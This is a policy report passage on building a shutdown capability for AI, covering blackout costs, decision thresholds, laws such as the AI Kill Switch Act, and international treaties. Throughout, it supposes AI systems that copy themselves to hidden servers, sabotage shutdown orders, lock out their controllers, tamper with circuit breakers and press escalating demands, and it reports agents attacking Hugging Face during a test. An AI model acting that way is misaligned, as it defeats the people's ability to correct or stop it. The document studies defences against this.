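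## The cost of shutting down what people also rely on

Finding every hidden copy of Birch could require keeping networks or power off for weeks, and people need both at least as much as the AI systems do. The argument's fifth premise is that people can bear the harm this would cause, given the danger. Most of the evidence on that harm comes from accidents.

### What recent failures cost

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply in about 90 seconds. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control. *Obsolete electricity grid triggered blackout in Portugal and Spain, experts reveal* (Pacheco, 2025) reports that 60 million people lost power. Full restoration took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to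 Digital Substation's report on the official investigation.

A day later, Spain's main business lobby put the damage at €1.6 billion, or 0.1 per cent of GDP, according to Deccan Herald's *Post-blackout in Spain and Portugal, companies count the cost* (2025). That is about a third of one day's national output. The lobby also said oil refineries might need a week or more to resume full operation. Crónica Económica published a much lower estimate of under €400 million, but it covered only household spending. Households accounted for more than half of the spending lost over the next few days.

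Preventing another blackout has cost more than that. The Olive Press (2026) reports that Spain's grid operator has since relied more on gas and nuclear plants to keep the grid stable, at an extra cost of €666 million between May 2025 and March 2026.

The blackout also killed people, most of them after the power came back. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) estimates 167 extra deaths in Spain over the following two days, with a range of 28 to 300, particularly among women aged 85 and over. It finds no increase in Portugal. An earlier paper, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025), estimates 147 deaths over three days, with a range that includes zero.

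These figures are a poor guide to a longer shutdown. If the business lobby's estimate covers ten hours and costs rise in proportion to time, a week without power would cost Spain about €27 billion. The true cost would probably be higher, because hospital fuel and food stocks run out, and people can put off shopping for a day but not for a month. Costs are hard to estimate even after a blackout ends. *Operational and Economy-Wide Impacts of Compound Cyberattacks and Extreme Weather Events* (2022) reports that the US Department of Energy put the cost of the American part of the 2003 Northeast blackout at between $4 billion and $10 billion.

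The cost of software failures is no easier to estimate, since much of the loss is delayed work. On 11 November 2026, a defect in a network fix disrupted Microsoft's email and workplace tools around the world. Five days later, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed customers' payments. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, describe both outages but give no cost for either. They also report that the US National Security Agency lost an internal network that month because some systems did not restart properly after security updates. Anyone ending a deliberate shutdown would have to restart far more equipment.

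Better figures exist for the grounding of US flights on 13 November 2026. A network fault left air traffic controllers unable to talk to pilots reliably, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. The transport secretary, Sean Duffy, blamed a newly installed router that flooded others with data, but the router maker's parent company disputes this. There is no sign that AI was involved. *Thousands of flights canceled as airlines work to dig out* (Weissert, Funk and Golden, 2026) reports that Duffy said the FAA's new AI system had no connection to the failure.

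王 (2026) reports in *美国四大航司因停飞事件损失逾3亿美元* that airlines cancelled over 18,000 flights in three days and delayed nearly 28,000 more. The investment firm Bernstein estimated that the four largest airlines lost $345 million. Vasile (2026) writes in *Ground Stop Could Cost U.S. Airlines Hundreds of Millions of Dollars* that losses for all American carriers could exceed $500 million. Neither figure includes passengers' losses, and Duffy thought the full cost might run to billions of dollars.

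### When a shutdown is worth its cost

The FAA accepted a certain and large cost to avoid an uncertain but worse one. Officials deciding whether to shut down AI systems would face the same kind of choice. Suppose they think there is a probability p that the systems will do harm H if nobody acts. A shutdown costs C whether or not the threat is real, and prevents a share s of the harm. Doing nothing has an expected cost of pH, and a shutdown has an expected cost of C + p(1 − s)H. The shutdown is the better choice when

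p > C/(sH)

If a shutdown does 1 unit of harm and the threat would do 100, a shutdown that prevents half of the threatened harm is worth doing once the threat is more than 2 per cent likely. If it prevents only a tenth, because it comes late or misses too many copies, the threat must be more than 10 per cent likely. If it prevents only a hundredth, it isn't worth doing even if the threat is certain, because it does as much harm as it prevents.

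Officials also have to compare a drastic shutdown with milder ones. Suppose the AI systems could do 100 units of harm. Closing the known data centres would do 0.2 units of damage and prevent 40 per cent of that harm, while cutting power to the whole region would do 1 unit of damage and prevent 50 per cent. Closing the data centres is better than doing nothing if the probability of the harm is above 0.5 per cent. Cutting the region's power is better than doing nothing above 2 per cent, but it is better than closing the data centres only above 8 per cent, because it does 0.8 units more damage and prevents only another 10 per cent of the harm.

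A low threshold means many false alarms. If officials always acted at exactly 2 per cent, 49 out of 50 shutdowns would be unnecessary. Better detection would still leave many false alarms because real threats are rare. Suppose one suspected crisis in a thousand is real, and a warning system flags 90 per cent of the real ones and 5 per cent of the others. Out of 100,000 suspected crises, it would flag 90 real ones and 4,995 false ones, so only 1.8 per cent of flagged crises would be real. The formula also treats each decision separately, but after several unnecessary blackouts, grid operators might ignore the next order, which would lower s when a shutdown was needed.

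The usual advice under uncertainty is to postpone any step that can't be undone. Here that mostly favours shutting down early, because people can restore power after a mistake but may never regain control of a system that has spread. But some of the damage from a shutdown is permanent too, as the deaths in Spain show. Waiting a day for better evidence is sensible if Cedar is confined to one building, but dangerous if it is copying itself to others.

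The formula becomes unreliable when the possible harm is enormous. If H is a million instead of 100, because it includes human extinction, the formula favours a shutdown with a C of 1 that prevents half of the harm once the probability of catastrophe exceeds two in a million. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe that precisely, so officials who followed the formula might cut the power because of a rumour. A long shutdown could itself cause social collapse, which would make C enormous too, and the result would then depend on the ratio of two guesses. The totals also leave out who is harmed. The patients who die in a blackout may have had no part in creating the danger, and some people would object to sacrificing them for a small reduction in risk even if the totals favoured it.

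The calculation is more useful for comparing shutdown plans than for deciding whether to order a shutdown. Even if officials can't estimate p to within a factor of ten, they can still see that doubling the share of harm prevented lowers the threshold as much as halving the cost.

### Three classes of response

Gruetzemacher uses three severity classes, whose costs differ by roughly an order of magnitude, to match responses to incidents. The responses also depend on whether the AI system is working against people or got out of control by accident.

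| Class | What people restrict | Against a hostile system | After an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Closer monitoring, isolating the system, using other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, limits on what the software can reach, human checkpoints |
| 1 | Some computing, networks or robots | Cutting networks and denying computing power, with other countries' help | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks |
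| 2 | Power and production over wide areas | Shutting down critical infrastructure despite catastrophic damage | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries |

Gruetzemacher expects a jump between Class 0 and Class 1, because a system that has outgrown one data centre has probably spread to many. A collective off-switch for Alder, Birch and Cedar would therefore usually start at Class 1. Class 2 would probably disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher reserves Class 2 for cases where people are about to lose control of their future, and asks for both very strong confirmation and approval at the highest political level.

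The formula can recommend acting at 2 per cent, but the threshold rises with the losses the shutdown would cause. If a Class 2 shutdown causes losses of 30 and prevents half of a harm of 100, the threshold is 60 per cent.

Gruetzemacher also proposes that a class of response becomes justified when the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the response would do. This matches the formula if the threat is certain and the shutdown prevents all of the harm. If the shutdown prevents only a tenth of the harm, the harm has to be ten times the damage the shutdown does. Only future harm counts, because a shutdown can't undo the damage Cedar has already done, though that damage is evidence of what Cedar might do next.

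For accidents, Gruetzemacher recommends pre-installed circuit breakers that act automatically and reset quickly. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut themselves down when they leave safe limits. Disconnecting Alder from Birch for ten minutes would disrupt so little that such halts would be worth having even if most were false alarms.

A hostile system calls for deliberate escalation. People authorise each step, starting with the mildest, and keep it in force until they have confirmed that the threat is gone, because a breaker that resets itself would give the system another chance to act. But escalation takes time, and the system can use each mild step as a warning to prepare for the next.

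Responders may not know at first which kind of incident they are facing, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the framework doesn't include a way to tell the kinds apart. Automatic breakers are a bad fit for Class 2 incidents, where one false alarm could be a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher would still consider them, with extreme thresholds, in case an AI system had left people unable to act. Gruetzemacher also wants breakers that disconnect if anyone tampers with them. This stops an AI system from disabling a breaker, but it also lets an attacker cause a shutdown by damaging one.

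### The electromagnetic pulse

A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse is about as extreme as a shutdown could get. The pulse from a nuclear weapon exploding high above the ground induces high voltages in wires below, which can damage electronics and power equipment. Vermeer considered this as one of the options for the United States acting alone.

The pulse's effect on AI systems is very uncertain. At its strongest, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna and ruin small components attached to it. But a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field to about a tenth of its strength, and many devices have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer thinks the buildings used for large-scale computing may be especially well shielded, and sees no practical way to find out without setting off a real pulse.

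Covering a large enough area would also be difficult. The pulse from one explosion can cover more than a million square kilometres, but it exceeds 75 per cent of its peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. The explosions would have to be spaced out in time so that the atmosphere could recover between them.

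Long wires pick up more energy from the pulse than short ones, so the power grid is more exposed than the chips. Like any regional blackout, the pulse might therefore cut power to homes and hospitals before it stopped the data centres. Vermeer points out that the attack makes sense only if it hurts the AI more than it hurts people's ability to respond, which it may not do if the AI has shielded robots or backups.

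Other nuclear powers would also see what looked exactly like the start of a nuclear attack, and might retaliate. In the formula, that risk adds to the cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the pulse itself costs 20 and there is a 30 per cent chance of a nuclear war that costs 100. The expected cost is 20 + 30, or 50. If the pulse would prevent half of a harm of 100, it would break even only if the threat were certain. Vermeer reaches a similar conclusion without these numbers, and thinks cutting power to a data-centre cluster or a region would probably be better if people can identify the targets.

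### As people come to depend on AI

The harms so far come mostly from losing electricity, networks and ordinary software. A shutdown also takes away the AI systems themselves, and that loss will grow as people hand more work to them. If Alder runs hospital records, Birch clears payments and Cedar manages the supply of medicines, then even a perfectly targeted shutdown would stop all three services.

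The table gives the break-even probability for a harm of 100 as the cost of a shutdown rises.

| Cost of the shutdown | If it prevents half of the harm | If it prevents a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 50% |
| 20 | 40% | Never pays |

The harm would probably grow too, since a system that runs hospitals can do more damage than one that writes software. If cost and harm both doubled, the threshold would stay the same. But a hospital that replaces its record-keeping staff with Alder raises the cost of a shutdown even if Alder is no more dangerous than before.

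This can happen without anyone planning it. Alder's owner has ordinary commercial reasons to make the product hard to do without, and each hospital that buys it saves money. No customer is charged for making Alder harder for everyone else to shut down. Gruetzemacher counts the end of this process as a form of accidental loss of control, in which people have lost the skills to manage alone or can no longer agree to turn the systems off. A circuit breaker is little help because there is no sudden event to trigger it, and tripping it would cut off services that people had come to need.

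Dependence also weakens the switch as a threat. According to Gruetzemacher, the threat of a shutdown could deter a hostile AI system from trying to take control, but only if the system believes people would carry it out. If a shutdown would kill more people than the system's first demands would, the system might reasonably expect people to give in. It could then keep making demands, each too small to justify a shutdown.

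### Making the switch cheaper to use

People can act in advance to make a shutdown less disruptive. If the most capable AI systems ran in separate facilities from hospital records and payment systems, officials could close the AI facilities without interrupting those services. The facilities would also need their own grid connections, so that cutting their power didn't black out the neighbours. The big cloud companies currently run AI models alongside everyone else's software, so separating them would be expensive. Separate sites with their own generators would also be harder to shut down from outside.

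Separation doesn't help a hospital that needs Alder itself, so the hospital needs a fallback, such as staff who can still do the work, printed records or simpler software that runs on its own machines. If fallbacks cut the cost of a shutdown from 20 to 5, the threshold in the first column of the table would fall from 40 to 10 per cent. Officials would then be more willing to act on imperfect evidence, and a hostile system would have more reason to take the threat of a shutdown seriously.

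Gruetzemacher suggests starting with food, because researchers have already studied how to feed people after normal supplies collapse, although no government has acted on their findings. Medicines and electricity also need plans. Jackson (2026) likewise argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that resilience should be a core part of national AI strategy. These preparations are easier to agree on than a limit on AI development because they also help after storms, cyberattacks and ordinary faults.

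Fallbacks cost money every year, and competition discourages them. A bank that keeps enough staff to work without Birch pays for people it rarely needs, which puts it at a disadvantage to a rival that doesn't. Spain started paying for a more stable grid only after the blackout. Governments might therefore have to require fallbacks, as they require fire exits, and test them. In a drill, a hospital could run without Alder for a day, with Alder still available if something went wrong. The drill would keep the staff in practice and let officials measure part of C before they had to make decisions in an emergency.

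## Who may order a shutdown within one country

A shutdown is less disruptive to a hospital that has practised working without Alder, but somebody still has to order it. The argument's sixth premise is that somebody has this trigger authority. The United States has most of the world's AI computing power, but according to *The Law of Stop*, no American law written for AI lets an official halt a running system.

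The ability to stop a machine and the authority to do so often belong to different people. An escalator is an exception, because anyone present may press its emergency button, but people may still fail to press it. *The Law of Stop* describes an accident near Boston in February 2026 in which a man fell and his shirt caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. In a data centre, the more likely problem is a lack of authority. Technicians can switch off the servers in minutes, but doing so on their own judgement might break contracts with every customer in the building.

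### An order needs the right recipient

Feldgoise and colleagues call whoever has technical control over a particular kind of shutdown its "intervention owner". Before officials issue an order, they have to work out where the incident is coming from, which action would halt it with the least disruption, who owns that action and how to reach them. They also need a way to check that the action worked.

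The answers depend on the incident. If a criminal is misusing Birch through an ordinary customer account, Birch's owner can close the account. If Birch has copied itself to a server rented under a false name, its owner may have no access to that server, but the cloud company does. If nobody knows which server the copy is on, officials may have to go to the people who run the building, the network or the power supply. In the last two cases, a lawful order to Birch's owner might not stop the copy, even if the owner obeyed at once.

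Before an emergency, officials would therefore need a list of intervention owners, with phone numbers that someone answers day and night. They would also need authority over the companies on the list. In the running example, orders to the two cloud companies could stop Alder, Birch and Cedar even if all three owners refused to cooperate, but only if the law allowed an official to give those orders.

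### A shutdown by export control

The US government has already used a law meant for something else to force a developer to withdraw its best models. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. *The Law of Stop* cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Full access returned on 1 July, after Anthropic trained a filter to block the bypass.

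The government never published the order or stated its legal basis. Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, and that other public models had similar abilities. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises a similar conclusion by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, that the United States has enormous power over leading AI models but no coherent rules for when to use it.

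The episode is evidence that officials can, within hours, improvise the authority to order a shutdown when the company cooperates. OpenAI also delayed a model release that month at the government's request, under protest, although only voluntary agreements backed the request.

But the June order restricted who could use the models and did not stop them from running. If the department issued such orders to the owners of Alder, Birch and Cedar, the systems might lose all their customers within an afternoon while every chip kept running. That would be enough if the danger came from malicious users, but it might achieve almost nothing if the systems were acting on their own.

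### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

In July 2026, members of Congress Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a more direct power. Their bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would apply to companies that offer a very large AI system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. A system counts as very large if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices. Companies would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off particular users or all of them, and shut the system down completely.

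This first part of the bill is useful even if nobody ever issues an order. *The Law of Stop* finds that none of the leading developers' safety frameworks provides for halting a model already running.

The second part gives the trigger to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the head of the government's cybersecurity agency after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The secretary could order a company to take "action proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of an incident, once one of these had happened outside structured testing:

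- The system sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It did something its developer or operator had not intended, and at least ten people died or the damage reached $100 million.
- It hid an ability, intention or action from the mechanisms meant to monitor or stop it.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator had not intended, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

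Only the second of these requires any harm, so the secretary could act before a disaster. But Cedar must already have done something on the list, so a forecast that it will escape next week would not be enough by itself.

An order would take effect before any hearing. Suppose the secretary orders Birch's owner to shut it down at noon on a Monday. The owner has until noon on Wednesday to ask the secretary to reconsider, and Birch must stay off in the meantime. The secretary then has five days to reply, and if no reply comes, the request counts as refused. The owner can also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's decision. Officials must verify the shutdown. While Birch is off, its owner must preserve the model's parameters, which is useful for investigators but also means that somebody could start Birch again.

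### One company at a time

The bill authorizes selective shutdowns. Each order goes to "the covered entity at issue", meaning the company whose system caused the incident. To stop Alder, Birch and Cedar, the secretary would need a finding against each. If Birch had sabotaged its off-switch but Alder and Cedar had done nothing wrong so far, the bill would provide no grounds for stopping those two, even if officials expected them to exploit Birch's absence.

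It also largely leaves out the owners of the shared infrastructure. A cloud company that sells access to a large model as its own service might qualify, but data-centre landlords, Internet carriers, electric utilities and companies that only rent out chips would not, even though a collective off-switch depends most on them.

The revenue threshold leaves another gap. The mid-sized firm that loses control of its adapted model in the Brown University scenario probably earns too little from AI for the bill to cover it. The bill might cover the original developer, but an order to that company would achieve nothing. The secretary could widen the definitions by rule, and would have to update them every year, but a new rule is unlikely to be ready during an attack.

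Even the incident that gave the bill its publicity might not have qualified. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and the bill excludes events in "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the agents escaped that environment. But the bill doesn't define the other kinds of structured testing, and a company resisting an order would point this out.

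A company that ignored an order could face a fine of up to $20 million a day. A fine that large would be ruinous for a company near the revenue threshold, which earns about $1.4 million a day from its AI system. The secretary could impose the fine only after giving the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing. Alternatively, the secretary could ask the Attorney General to sue. The bill doesn't authorise officials to enter a data centre and turn off the machines.

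Fines are also useless against a system that has taken control from its owner. *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion article against the bill, opens with an AI system that has changed the passwords on its servers and locked out its human controllers. The owner in that story couldn't obey the secretary's order even though they would want to. The people who run the building might be able to carry it out, if somebody had the authority to instruct them.

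### Who is behind the attack

Officials may have to decide whom to stop before they know who is responsible. In four runs of RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, a simulated US security council faced an attack, and its response changed depending on who the attack was attributed to.

Attribution would also matter legally, because the bill's test for deaths and damage covers only conduct that a developer or operator did not intend. If Birch's owner had built it and deliberately used it to attack a power grid, the owner would have committed serious crimes, but the attack might not qualify as an incident on which the secretary could act. Police and prosecutors could act, although probably more slowly.

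The secretary would also need to know whose system it was, because an order must go to a particular company. Hugging Face could remove the intruders in July without knowing where they came from, because it was defending its own machines. Similarly, an official with power over infrastructure who knew that an attack was coming from a certain data centre could have the centre closed first and find out afterwards whether Alder, Birch or Cedar was to blame.

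### California and other governments

The Lieu and Moran bill had not become law by early December 2026, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January. Feldgoise and colleagues list two related federal proposals, Senate bill S. 5417 and a House bill from Representative Kean.

In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of large models to be able to carry out a full shutdown. On 18 September 2026, he signed an executive order that revived the idea, as Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The order asked experts to consider a shutdown switch but did not require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026).

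Two months later, the state published recommendations that go further. They would require companies to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch* (2026) reports that the state could use this power when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. Companies would also have to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority".

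California is home to some of the largest AI companies, so its orders could reach the people who manage many leading models. It has less power over data centres in other states, because its officials can't send an inspector to Texas or Ohio to check whether the servers are off.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who could order a stop | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export-control order | Used in June, since lifted | US Commerce Department | One developer |
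| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in the US House | Secretary of Homeland Security | A large company that operates the model |
| California's recommendations | No bill yet | State officials | AI companies |
| EU AI Act | Adopted in 2024 | Not specified | Companies that use high-risk systems |

European law requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk AI systems with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Companies that use such systems must suspend them if they have reason to think there is a serious risk. South Korean law allows an emergency shutdown of some digital services, but only at a government agency's request. The British government has refused to take similar powers.

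*The Law of Stop* surveyed 40 laws, policies and company frameworks on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding duties to stop a system. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may resume.

The same article examined 1,213 incidents in which AI systems caused harm, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 per cent of them. Where a stop had been possible, people mostly lacked the legal authority in cases of deepfakes, fraud and similar harms, and mostly lacked the technical means in cases involving vehicles, robots and autonomous agents. The proportions are rough, because two language models classified the incidents and judging whether someone could have stopped a system involves much guesswork. But they suggest that a new legal power would be least effective for the systems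 that most resemble Alder, Birch and Cedar, unless governments also required working switches.

### A power over infrastructure

The article proposes emergency authority to order a stop "at the infrastructure layer" and a duty to maintain the means of stopping a system at every point where it can be stopped. This proposal comes much closer to a collective off-switch than any of the measures in the table.

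American regulators already issue orders of this kind for aircraft. In March 2019, after two crashes abroad, the Federal Aviation Administration grounded two models of the Boeing 737 with one emergency order. It didn't have to find fault with each airline, because the danger came from the aircraft they all flew. A similar law for AI could let an official order all data centres above a certain size to shut down after finding that the systems in them were jointly dangerous.

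The comparison is imperfect because aviation regulators know where the aircraft are, and a grounded aircraft can't copy itself elsewhere. The regulator also had evidence from two crashes. *The Law of Stop* concludes that courts and agencies are fairly good at stopping machines once the harm is visible, but much worse at stopping catastrophes that develop faster than officials can gather evidence. For such catastrophes, the law would have to specify in advance what evidence justifies a shutdown and name an official who can act on it the same day.

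The campaign group ControlAI argues for such a power in *An AI 'Kill Switch'*. If one developer notices a serious problem in another's system, it might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to shut the system down. A regulator might also need to stop several companies at once, and has no established way to do so. Competition strengthens this argument, because Alder's owner may be reluctant to stop voluntarily while Birch and Cedar keep running, but has less to lose if one order stops all three.

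### Abuse, mistakes and forged orders

The most serious objection is that a government could use the power against companies it dislikes. In 2026, the Pentagon tried to blacklist Anthropic under a procurement law previously used against foreign adversaries. A federal judge found this was probably unlawful retaliation for the company's speech, according to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful AI Models?*. An order that stops a company's main product within hours could do far more damage than a blacklist, and the company might lose its customers before a court ruled.

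Supporters can reply that the government already has this power in practice, as the June export order showed, and that a law would at least limit it. The Lieu and Moran bill requires a specific finding and a report to Congress and provides a route to the courts, which is better than an unpublished order with no stated legal basis. But the secretary and the two officials the secretary must consult all serve the same president, and the bill does not say when an order expires. A law could require a judge to approve each order within a day or two and make it lapse after a week unless the judge renewed it. This would delay a genuine shutdown very little, since the machines would already be off while the judge decided.

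A collective order is in one way harder to abuse than a selective one. A president who wanted to punish Alder's owner would gain little from an order that also closed Birch, Cedar and half the country's online services. But officials could still abuse a collective order if they can grant exemptions. If Birch's owner is a political ally and officials exempt its data centre as essential infrastructure, the order would hurt Alder and Cedar and give Birch their customers. Any exemptions should therefore be listed before the emergency, by service, such as hospitals and payments, rather than by company.

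Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it is still dangerously unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The Lieu and Moran bill specifies who may give the order and whose system it would stop, but it is weaker on when. An AI system that disregards an instruction in a "high-stakes context" could count as out of control, and a hospital's chatbot might do that routinely. The bill's requirement of proportionate action should prevent a full shutdown over something so small, but the secretary would decide what is proportionate. A power to shut down infrastructure would need much narrower conditions, because a false alarm would harm many companies and patients unconnected to the suspected system.

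Due process is harder to provide when an order covers many companies. Under the bill, one company loses its service before it can argue its case, but it at least knows the accusation against its system. If officials close a whole data centre to stop Cedar, hundreds of other tenants lose their service without being accused of anything. Compensation would be the obvious remedy. It might also make officials more careful, though a government that expected to pay a huge sum might hesitate too long.

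A legal power to order shutdowns also gives attackers a way to trigger one without breaking into the switch, by sending its operators a convincing false order. A hostile AI system might do this to remove a rival, or to discredit later, real orders. Operators can protect themselves by calling back on a known number and requiring codes from two separate offices. Because these checks take time, an operator with 90 minutes to comply may be tempted to skip them. Officials and operators would therefore need to practise the checks in the same drills in which hospitals learn to work without Alder.

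## Shared control of a shutdown among several countries

A shutdown order from the US government has no force in Inner Mongolia. American officials could stop most of the world's AI, because most of its computing power is in the United States, but any systems still running abroad would then face no American competition. The data centres that run Alder, Birch and Cedar are in two countries, so both governments have to act, and they have to agree beforehand on who may give the signal to shut down.

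### A treaty to limit training

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want governments to build an "off switch", the technical and legal means to halt dangerous AI development everywhere if they decide to. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI have drafted a treaty for such a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The treaty would ban building AI much smarter than people at every mental task until people know how to do so safely, which could take decades.

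The draft bans anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations. Training runs that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no approval. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, so companies had already passed the limit when the draft came out.

To make the limits enforceable, governments would have 120 days to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared buildings that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take about a week to do 10²² calculations. A banned run of 10²⁴ calculations on a hidden cluster of that size would therefore take almost two years.

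These rules restrict training and let existing models keep running. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if running a model is itself dangerous, governments would need more invasive controls. The draft would leave a cluster of sixteen H100s unmonitored, and its 1,280 GB of memory is enough for two copies of the 500 GB trillion-parameter model described earlier. If Cedar is already dangerous, the treaty would not stop it, but would make a shutdown much easier, because governments would have a register of the large sites, inspectors inside them and fewer places to close.

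Scher and colleagues assume in their draft that the parties don't trust each other. They expect China to assume that the United States is hiding chips, and the United States to assume the same of China. Both countries would therefore run their own checks with satellites and spies, in addition to the checks run by a shared technical body, and all parties would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

An executive council, at first made up only of the United States and China, would decide by consensus. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions. The council would also have to approve any surprise inspection of a suspected site, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. After approval, the host country would have 24 hours to open the site, which is enough time for Cedar to send ten copies of a one-terabyte file abroad over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

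Another article lets a country take "Protective Actions" by itself, including cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres, if it has credible evidence that someone is about to build superintelligence. These should be a last resort, and the council would review them only afterwards, but the other parties promise not to treat a proportionate action as aggression. Scher and colleagues' draft therefore lets either power decide alone to attack, even though an inspection needs the consent of both.

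### Deterrence by sabotage

Countries can already threaten to attack each other's AI projects without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, predicts a stand-off that it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). It argues that a great power would spy on any rival AI project that threatened its survival, then threaten the project, and attack it if necessary. The attacks could start with hacking and go as far as missile strikes on data centres and their power plants. If every government expects this, the threat should deter them all from trying to race far ahead. To make the stand-off more stable, the paper proposes that governments keep their data centres vulnerable and explain in advance how they would escalate. It also suggests off-switches under joint control.

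MAIM needs no vote and very little trust, which makes it the easiest of these arrangements to start. But a country can only deter projects it can detect. Although spies can find a huge construction site, satellite photographs don't show better training methods, and the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by about a factor of three each year. A government that expects an attack could also spread its chips over many sites. The gravest objection is that a missile strike on a nuclear power's territory could start a nuclear war, and a country that feared falling permanently behind might take that risk.

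MAIM is also poorly suited to a collective shutdown because it is meant to stop a government from gaining a decisive lead. If Alder escapes from its American owner, China may have a reason to attack the data centre, but the threat of that attack won't deter Alder unless Alder cares about the data centre. If Alder, Birch and Cedar have escaped in both countries, each government has to worry about the other's data centres and also shut down its own, which threatening a rival doesn't help it do.

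### One stock of chips with many switches

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy (MSADS) is a proposal to build on MAIM and repair it. Governments would create an international body to hold most of the world's leading AI chips at one or a few sites far from cities. The body would develop AI there and monitor everything the systems exchanged with the outside world. If a member broke the rules, the body could withdraw that member's access to the best models and, in serious cases, to computing power in general.

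The member governments would hold their own remote off-switches for the machines, which about 30 per cent of the members could activate together. That figure is only an illustration, and the proposal allows for a higher one. In an extreme case, a single country could bomb the site. The proposal separates these powers so that nobody, including the international body, can shield a dangerous project, and no single government can use the remote switches alone.

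Of the three plans, MSADS comes closest to a collective off-switch because Alder, Birch and Cedar would all be in a few known buildings, with a means of stopping them designed in advance. But governments would first have to hand over their most valuable chips, which is a lot to ask of the country that has most of them. The switches would also have to work even if an owner tried to defeat them. Copies on private servers would remain out of reach, as under any plan that depends on finding large clusters.

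### How many governments should have to agree

The plans differ most in how many countries it takes to trigger a shutdown. Requiring more countries to agree reduces the number of shutdowns caused by false alarms, but those countries may hesitate too long in a real emergency.

Suppose five governments share the decision. When there is no real emergency, each mistakenly calls for a shutdown with probability 5 per cent. When there is one, each fails to call for it with probability 30 per cent. These rates are invented, and for now the governments err independently. If each calls for a shutdown with probability p, the chance that at least k of the n governments do so is the sum, from j = k to n, of

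C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n−j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j governments out of n. For a false shutdown p is 0.05, so if three of the five must agree, the chance is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵, or about 0.12 per cent. For a real emergency p is 0.7, and the chance of failure is whatever is left over from 1.

| Governments that must agree, out of five | False shutdown | Failure in a real emergency |
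|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 0.24% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 16.3% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 47.2% |
| 5 | Near zero | 83.2% |

These chances are for a single crisis. If any one of the five governments can trigger a shutdown, the chance of at least one needless shutdown over ten false scares is 92 per cent. Requiring all five to agree practically rules out needless shutdowns, but the switch then fails in five out of six emergencies.

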